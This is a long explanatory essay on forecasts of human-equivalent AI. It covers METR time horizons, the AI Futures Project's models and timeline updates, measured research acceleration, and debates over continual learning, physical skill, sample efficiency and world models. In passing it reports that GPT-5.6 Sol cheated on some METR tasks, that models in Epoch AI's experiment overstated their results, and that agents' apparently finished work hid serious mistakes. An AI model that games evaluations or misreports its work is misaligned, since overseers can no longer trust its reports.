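Forecasters who expect human-equivalent AI within a few years usually extend a trend in what AI can already do. The best-known trend is the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, which has lately doubled about every four months. If that pace or the slower pace of earlier years continues, AI will be able to finish a software project that would take a programmer a year between 2028 and 2030. Some forecasters also expect AI to speed up AI research. In November 2026, the most prominent of these forecasters concluded that AI would probably be able to replace the researchers at AI companies in 2027.

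### How does METR measure a time horizon?

The trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed describing a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person completes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no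 reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

Each model attempts each task six times. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which amounts to the formula

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*b*.

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, *t* is the time people need, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. The 80% horizon is shorter because an 80% chance of success requires odds of four to one.

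Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours. Those two points fit a *b* of 1, so the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. On that curve, the model would finish two-thirds of eight-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and does not show that a model can work reliably. On the same curve, Mythos Preview would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates.

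A long task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### How long are the tasks now?

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time was therefore about six months between the first two models and just over three months between the last two. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or just over four months.

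*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

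This is faster than METR's staff expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Astra reached about 40 hours in September.

The measurements are much less certain for long tasks than for short ones. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A horizon that doubled every four months would take about fifteen months to grow from the lower figure to the higher one. Before the November update, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks. METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Choices about the curve can matter less than the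 shortage of tasks. METR (2026) calculated that capping task lengths at eight hours would shorten the 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%.

How cheating is scored can change the estimate much more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours when counting those runs as failures, 71 hours when excluding them, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. If the horizon doubles every four months, growing from the lowest figure to the highest would take more than eighteen months.

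Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from METR's own peers. If better-chosen people would need half as long for every task, all the horizons would halve. This would delay a forecast by one doubling time, or about four months, but leave the rate of growth unchanged. An error that grew with the length of the task would distort the forecast more, because it would change that rate.

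Doubling the length of a task may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. By Lee's figures, models made most of the easier gains between GPT-4 and o1. They have since made harder gains in less time, which suggests that the recent acceleration is real if the measurements on long tasks are even roughly right.

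### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait until it reaches a target is the doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon). If the target is a project that takes a person a work year of 2,000 hours, a 16-hour horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. In the table, the wait from 16 hours starts in May 2026, when METR published the result for Mythos Preview, and the wait from 40 hours, a working week, starts with Astra's release in September.

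| Present 50% horizon | Doubling time | Wait | Work year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 months | 28 months | September 2028 |
| 16 hours | 7 months | 49 months | June 2030 |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | 20 months | May 2028 |
| 40 hours | 4 months | 23 months | August 2028 |
| 40 hours | 7 months | 40 months | Around the end of 2029 |

With a four-month doubling time, the new starting value hardly changes the date, because Astra's result was close to the existing trend. The doubling time and the required success rate matter more. On the curve for Mythos Preview, requiring 80% success adds two doublings, or eight months at the four-month rate, and requiring 99% adds between six and seven doublings, or more than two years.

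METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown since. This does not guarantee that the trend will continue for another six doublings.

The date also applies to only one ability. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of paid work by several orders of magnitude, and its tasks are tidier than most jobs because they require no colleagues and a program can check the answer. The people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, so an eight-hour task would take a new recruit a day but might take someone who knows the code much less time.

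### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, uses such trends in a much larger calculation. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent, all within 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this would probably take longer. Kokotajlo later told a reader of the group's blog that his median had been 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's the early 2030s.

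In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier calculations with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. This stage ends with the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI automates what the group calls "research taste", the judgement needed to choose which experiments to run and learn the right lessons from them. In the third, AI systems do the research that improves them, and an intelligence explosion may follow.

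Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor than it speeds up coding, because researchers also wait for experiments. If a project spends half its time on coding and half on running experiments, coding ten times as fast makes the whole project less than twice as fast. Better judgement in the second stage can have a larger effect than faster coding in the first, because it also makes some experiments unnecessary.

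The third stage depends on whether AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose that one major improvement takes a year, that each improvement doubles the speed of research, and that each one requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. The second improvement takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and an endless series of them would fit into four years. If each improvement instead requires three times as much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months and progress slows. The AI researcher Ege Erdil, among others, doubts that better software alone could cause an explosion.

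The first version of the model used METR's horizon to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, so each forecaster had to choose the horizon that an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo chose an 80% horizon of three years, and Lifland chose one of about 125 years. By the formula above, the difference is 5.4 doublings. Both assumed at the time that each doubling would take 5.5 months, so 5.4 doublings would take about two and a half years. That is close to the gap between their medians of late 2029 and early 2032.

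They also had to decide whether the doublings would speed up. Kokotajlo thinks they will, because AI starts a task ahead of a person but gains less from each extra hour of work. On his account, the horizon is the point where the person catches up. Suppose the AI starts ten points ahead and the person gains one point an hour. The person catches up after 100 hours if the AI gains 0.9 points an hour, and after 1,000 hours if it gains 0.99. If the AI gains as much as the person, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite.

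A physicist commenting on the blog replied that extra time brings diminishing returns to people and machines alike. On this view, the horizon will stay finite, but AI doesn't need an infinite one to outdo programmers, and a one-month horizon at 80% success might already be enough. Kokotajlo agreed that returns diminish, but said his conclusion still held when he allowed for this. He also accepted that it was reasonable to assume steady doubling and a lower target, and the model has a setting for that.

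The choice between a constant and a shrinking doubling time matters most for distant targets. If every doubling takes four months, a 40-hour horizon reaches one work year after 23 months and 125 work years after 50 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches one work year after 18 months and 125 work years after 29 months.

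### How have the group's dates moved?

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The time horizons METR measured had kept growing fast with new models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier, but it rests on a judgement that METR's measurements cannot confirm.

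By August the group had become dissatisfied with the horizon as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. One uses the leading AI company's revenue and a guess at how much a company with an automated coder would earn. The other, which they prefer, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

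An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028.

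The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who relied on AI were less willing to take part. If the uplift in August was really 1.04 and Kokotajlo's other assumptions are unchanged, his forecast moves two years later, to the spring of 2030.

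Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had not seen each other's estimates. The group also clarified in August that its dates are based on AI companies going as fast as they technically can, so a delay caused by a deliberate slowdown would not count against the forecasts.

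Another check is to compare events with the original scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had averaged about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the average relied mostly on benchmark scores and data centres, while the group's own estimate of uplift was only 17% of its prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

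### Why did the forecast move to 2027?

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it.

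Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the causes of the acceleration multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

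They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They defined this roughly as an AI good enough that a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
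| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift for each point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the authors concluded that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, this milestone would probably come in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. The second milestone is much closer in meaning to human-equivalent AI, although it excludes physical work.

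The earliest date in the table is the least reliable because it comes from the few runs in which the model allowed for such a speed-up. When 96% of a model's predictions do not match events, the fault may lie in the model's structure, and discarding those predictions does not fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

The other dates also rely heavily on METR's study, but the public report omits most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* and Infobae. METR also acknowledged that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration,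 according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, though their analysis did not settle how much AI contributed.

METR's range is wide enough that its lower end would not have surprised forecasters, though its central estimate shocked them. At that lower end, 1.3, the same calculation that gives 1.74 puts the part due to AI at only about 1.2. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

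Forecasters who reject the headline forecast may still expect a short wait. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but said he would be surprised if nobody had something close to one by the end of 2028, unless people act to slow AI down.

### Can AI do AI research?

Experiments that give AI a whole research problem have had much less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*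 (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the costs of human and AI research. It used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took people about 16 hours and cost about $2,500, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The contest's organiser thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable but that many of them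 were unoriginal.

These results do not contradict a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, because AI can speed up a team without being able to replace it. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that people still direct the work. The results are evidence against the idea that AI can already do the research alone, though the models in METR's contest are older than Astra.

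Judgement seems to be a bigger obstacle than engineering. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models in the November tests to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees when given tasks from the organisation's own work. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

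Some evidence points the other way. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement, but only on tasks with checkable answers. In the AI Futures Model, AI must also exercise good judgement on open questions. The second stage could be short if training on checkable problems also improves judgement on open ones. Otherwise, the explosion could still be years away even if an automated coder arrives when forecast.

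### Do the trends hold in real work?

AI companies have begun to publish data on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes.

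These agents have a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with a working week for Astra in METR's tests. Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% success. At that level, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. A projection from benchmarks gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length, because METR timed newcomers to a project, who may need up to ten times as long as an expert on it.

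A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, so it would delay the forecast by only twenty months at the recent rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks predict.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks seem to give the forecasts more support. In October its agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, while in March they had succeeded on 23% of tasks half as long. The horizon at success rates in this range had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also estimates that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks are only two or three times shorter than METR's, and that the gap is not growing rapidly. It puts the horizon on large, easy-to-check software tasks at about twenty times METR's. The two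 accounts can both be right if AI is quickly becoming able to do longer tasks some of the time, but more slowly becoming reliable at them.

The date then depends on how much reliability the job requires. An 80% horizon of 2,000 hours is about 13 doublings from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026. It would arrive in early 2031 if each doubling took four months, in 2034 if each took seven months, and in 2039 if each took a year.

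## Which human abilities is AI said to lack, and how do they move the dates?

Sceptics of early dates most often say that AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills on the job. They also say it lacks physical skill, the ability to learn from few examples, and an understanding of how the world works. A missing ability that more training will supply may delay human-equivalent AI by only a few years, and forecasters can estimate that delay from recent progress. Nobody can reliably estimate the delay for an ability that requires a discovery, which could take three years or fifty.

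### Where does a language model keep information?

A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit of its network affects the others. Developers adjust them during training and normally leave them fixed while people use the model. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, calls the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training data. Patel quantifies the haziness by calculating that the weights of one version of Meta's Llama 3 hold about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data.

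The context is the text the model is working on, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. For each token of context, the same version of Llama 3 keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, roughly 35 million times as much as its weights store per token of training text. Karpathy compares the context to a person's working memory. A model often answers questions about a book roughly correctly from its weights, but it does much better with the relevant chapter in its context. Every new session starts with an empty context.

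Software can also keep notes or a database outside the model and copy parts of them into the context. This gives the system a lasting record, but the model has to reread it each time.

Developers could keep changing a model's weights after release, but new learning tends to overwrite old knowledge. Researchers noticed this "catastrophic forgetting" in small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large models, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The human brain avoids the problem by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that hardly overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly. Karpathy suspects that people move the day's experience into long-term memory during sleep, and sees no equivalent step in language models. As one remedy, he suggests giving each user a small set of extra weights and training only those.

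### A new employee's first six months

Patel made the gap widely known with an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). His favourite example is a human video editor, who after six months understands the channel, its audience and Patel's preferences, mostly from noticing small things and correcting mistakes. Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they improve like this, and less because of raw intelligence.

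An AI video editor with fixed weights could keep six months of experience only in its context or its notes. Suppose the editor reads or hears 150 words a minute for eight hours a day. Over 125 working days that comes to nine million words, or about 12 million tokens. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, the intermediate results for a context of that length would take up 3.8 terabytes, which would fill the fast memory of 48 H100 chips. A context of a million tokens would need four chips. If the price of chips fell by 30% a year and nothing else improved, the longer context would take seven years to become as cheap as the shorter one is now. Better designs could shorten that wait by cutting the memory per token, but the estimate leaves out the videos themselves, which would take up more memory.

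Notes take up much less space, but they preserve only what someone has put into words. Patel compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No pupil learns to play, however good the instructions become. Patel saw a milder form of this problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which condenses long sessions into summaries. After a summary, it would often undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

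Playing the saxophone is an extreme case, because words convey very little of how to blow a note. A lesson such as "this audience dislikes long introductions" is easy to write down. How much the missing ability matters therefore depends on how much of a job people can write down.

### How did Patel and Karpathy date the gap?

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes, including chasing up missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. The four-year gap is a rough measure of how much longer he expected the learning problem to take.

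Patel based both dates on analogies with earlier language models. He thought computer use was about where language had been at the time of GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. He saw no obvious way to make current models learn on the job, but GPT-1 had been new only seven years earlier, so another seven years seemed long enough for someone to find one. He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall after 2030, because developers could not keep increasing training compute more than fourfold a year.

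A co-author of *AI 2027* commented on Patel's essay that human-like learning would more likely arrive by the end of 2028. The co-author largely shared Patel's view of existing systems, but expected automated coding to speed up AI research so much that an idea otherwise due in 2032 would arrive in 2028.

Karpathy estimated that it would take about a decade to build agents that people would hire as they hire an employee or an intern. He thought the agents of October 2025 lacked continual learning, could not use computers well and were not intelligent enough. When Patel asked why this would take ten years instead of one or fifty, Karpathy cited some 15 years of seeing how predictions turned out. He said the problems seemed difficult but solvable, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

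Some of Karpathy's evidence went out of date within weeks. He had found coding agents of little use for building nanochat, a small chatbot whose code was unlike most code on the internet. He took this as a sign that they would struggle with original AI research. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he did about 80% of his coding by hand in November, and that by December agents did 80% of it. According to a later Decoder article, he still thought they needed human direction and judgement. By October 2026 he believed that the most advanced agents could do in weeks what had taken leading experts years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

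The agents improved this much because of better models, without learning on the job as people do. This fits a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on Patel's June essay. He agreed that learning on the job mattered, but thought something else held AI back in most useful tasks. In programming, for example, agents were often just confused.

Patel moved his date much further. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he still expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He thought it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He writes that earlier in 2026 he would have said it was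 at least most of a decade away.

Patel changed his mind because he came to see research differently, not because anyone had solved the memory problem. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), from late November, he says that GPT-6 still can't be his video editor. But AI had made rapid progress in mathematics by combining known ideas with great persistence, and he now thinks the same strengths are useful in AI research. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did, although discoveries always look easier in hindsight. If he is right, AI might find the next such idea without first being able to learn like a person.

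Measurement may slow that search down. Cindy Wu disputed Patel's argument, saying that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't cheat. If the only reliable test of on-the-job learning takes six months, for example, researchers can complete just two rounds of improvement a year, however fast they think. Patel answered that quicker measures exist, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. That measure is useful only if progress at games carries over to jobs.

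### Might longer contexts and better notes be enough?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI may not need human-like continual learning. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), he says a model can start with far broader knowledge than any employee and learn the rest from its context. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He guessed there was about an even chance that, within one to three years, AI would be able to do the video editor's job after studying past interviews, the history of edits and viewers' comments, and questioning the staff.

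Amodei's evidence came from programming, where Anthropic's engineers seldom complained that Claude lacked a year's experience at the company, because it could read the code they were working on. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code itself records much of what a newcomer has to learn. He also pointed out that contexts had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but not much in the following two years, and that people found models worse at using very long ones. Amodei regards these as engineering problems of training models on longer contexts and finding enough chip memory to run them.

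The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He bets that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of the editor's tasks if people spent six months training it as attentively as they would a new employee, though it would need copious notes and some continuing supervision. Nobody seems to have tried this for six months. Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games support the idea on a small scale, since software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning greatly raised its score. But those games last minutes, so they provide little evidence about lessons that build up over months.

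Other researchers want to change how networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas related to their algorithm, continual backprop. Sequoia is an investment firm and Sutton has a company to promote, so a working system would be better evidence than his remark.

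Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas predicted someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, that prediction looks wrong. Systems now work for much longer and keep better records than they did in 2025, but Forrester's analysts found that Astra still loses what it has learned when a session ends.

A fair test would give a person and an AI system the same new job and the same feedback for six months. The system would have closed the gap if it improved as much as the person, applied old lessons without being reminded and kept the skills it started with. The test should allow notes, which would make it more lenient than the framework that gave GPT-5 zero for memory storage.

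Patel expects large effects once systems pass such a test, because copies of a model could pool what they learn, and one model might in effect learn every job at once. The missing ability would then delay the intelligence revolution, which would be faster once it began.

### Why are physical skills so hard?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that computers can match adults at intelligence tests or draughts much more easily than they can match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this difference, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has improved perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. The brain does nearly all the work of seeing and walking unconsciously, so they feel easier than algebra, which people are not very good at.

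Karpathy gives the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of being born. It has had no time to learn such a complicated skill, so most of the skill must come from its genes. An AI developer has to supply such inherited abilities through training or design.

The evolutionary explanation accounts for people's surprise, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how long engineers will need. The age of a skill doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is for engineers to reproduce. Vision is far older than chess, yet AI went from the level of untrained people to that of trained people much faster in image classification than in chess.

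Patel argues in his December essay that the main thing robotics lacks is a good learning algorithm. People can do useful work with existing robots by remote control after little practice, so the robots' hands and motors are already good enough for many tasks. The software learns much less efficiently than people do, so developers have to collect examples of people picking up dishes and folding laundry in a thousand homes.

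To tell when the gap has closed, a tester could have people, working by remote control, and software take turns operating the same robot in homes that neither has seen. If only the people succeed at a chore, the software lacks some skill. If both fail, the robot needs better hardware. The cognitive part of the gap would be closed when the software did as well as the people across a wide range of chores.

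Folding laundry would not be enough for full automation. The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). A lack of physical skill can delay HLMI and the full automation of labour, which include manual work, but not a target limited to work at a computer.

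### Learning from few examples

A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words, which is 50,000 times as many. Amodei calls this difference a puzzle. He suggests that because a network starts with random weights, training supplies some of what evolution gives a newborn's brain, as well as what a child learns.

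The difference matters in any job with its own peculiarities. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that a network could easily learn. Patel objects that every laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and every worker has a hundred such tasks. Employers value people because people can learn these tasks without a separate training project for each.

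Reinforcement learning is part of the reason models need so many attempts. Karpathy explains that a model may try a mathematics problem hundreds of times, and the training then strengthens every step of the attempts that reached the right answer, including any wrong turns. A person would go back over one solution and ask which steps had helped.

Writers disagree about whether closing this gap requires a discovery. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says it probably does. Greenblatt thinks the difference is one of degree, because models are already getting better at judging their own work and at learning more from each attempt. He expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. He also argues that a system able to learn as much as a person from the same compute would surpass human level, because the largest training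 runs use far more compute than a human brain does in a lifetime.

AI companies may also work around the problem. One *AI 2027* author, commenting on Patel's December essay, imagines a system that needs a thousand times as much data as a person but has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. Such a system would learn most jobs faster than any individual. The extra copies would not help with a one-off task, such as winning a particular war, because they could not practise in a thousand similar wars.

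Patel's test of playing an unfamiliar video game would be good evidence of whether the gap has closed. With suitable software, Astra has already passed a small version of the test in ARC-AGI-3's games. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. A win would count only if the AI needed no more practice than a person and had not trained on similar games.

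### Does AI understand how the world works?

Yann LeCun thinks language models learn from the wrong material. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how each possible action would affect it. The agent can try out several plans in the model and carry out the best one. Someone about to pull a tablecloth from under a vase can foresee the result without having seen it happen. LeCun doubts that a system can learn such a model from text, because people rarely write down what everyone knows from looking and touching.

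In lectures, LeCun supports this by comparing what a child sees with what a language model reads. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. But a child may learn much less from a byte of vision than a model learns from a byte of text, since one moment looks almost the same as the next. People born blind also learn how objects behave, so this understanding cannot depend on those 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data.

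LeCun's alternative learns mainly from video. It predicts an abstract description of the scene rather than every pixel, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Assran and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model of this kind on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Using its predictions, robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data could pick up objects and put them down where a picture showed. The model had evidently learned something useful about acting from video, though moving objects on a table is much easier than housework.

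LeCun's view does not imply that AGI is far off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes him as thinking that the first AGI may well use deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, but not a language model. Sutton's position is similar in that he puts language models at about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is so much more complicated than any agent that the agent's model of it always needs updating. If they are right, a good world model and continual learning are parts of the same problem.

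Testers could check whether a system has a world model by showing it unfamiliar physical situations, asking what each of several actions would do, and then having it reach a goal that takes many steps. Success would show that the gap had closed. If that system were a language model trained in the usual way, LeCun would also have been wrong about where the ability has to come from.

### More training or a discovery?

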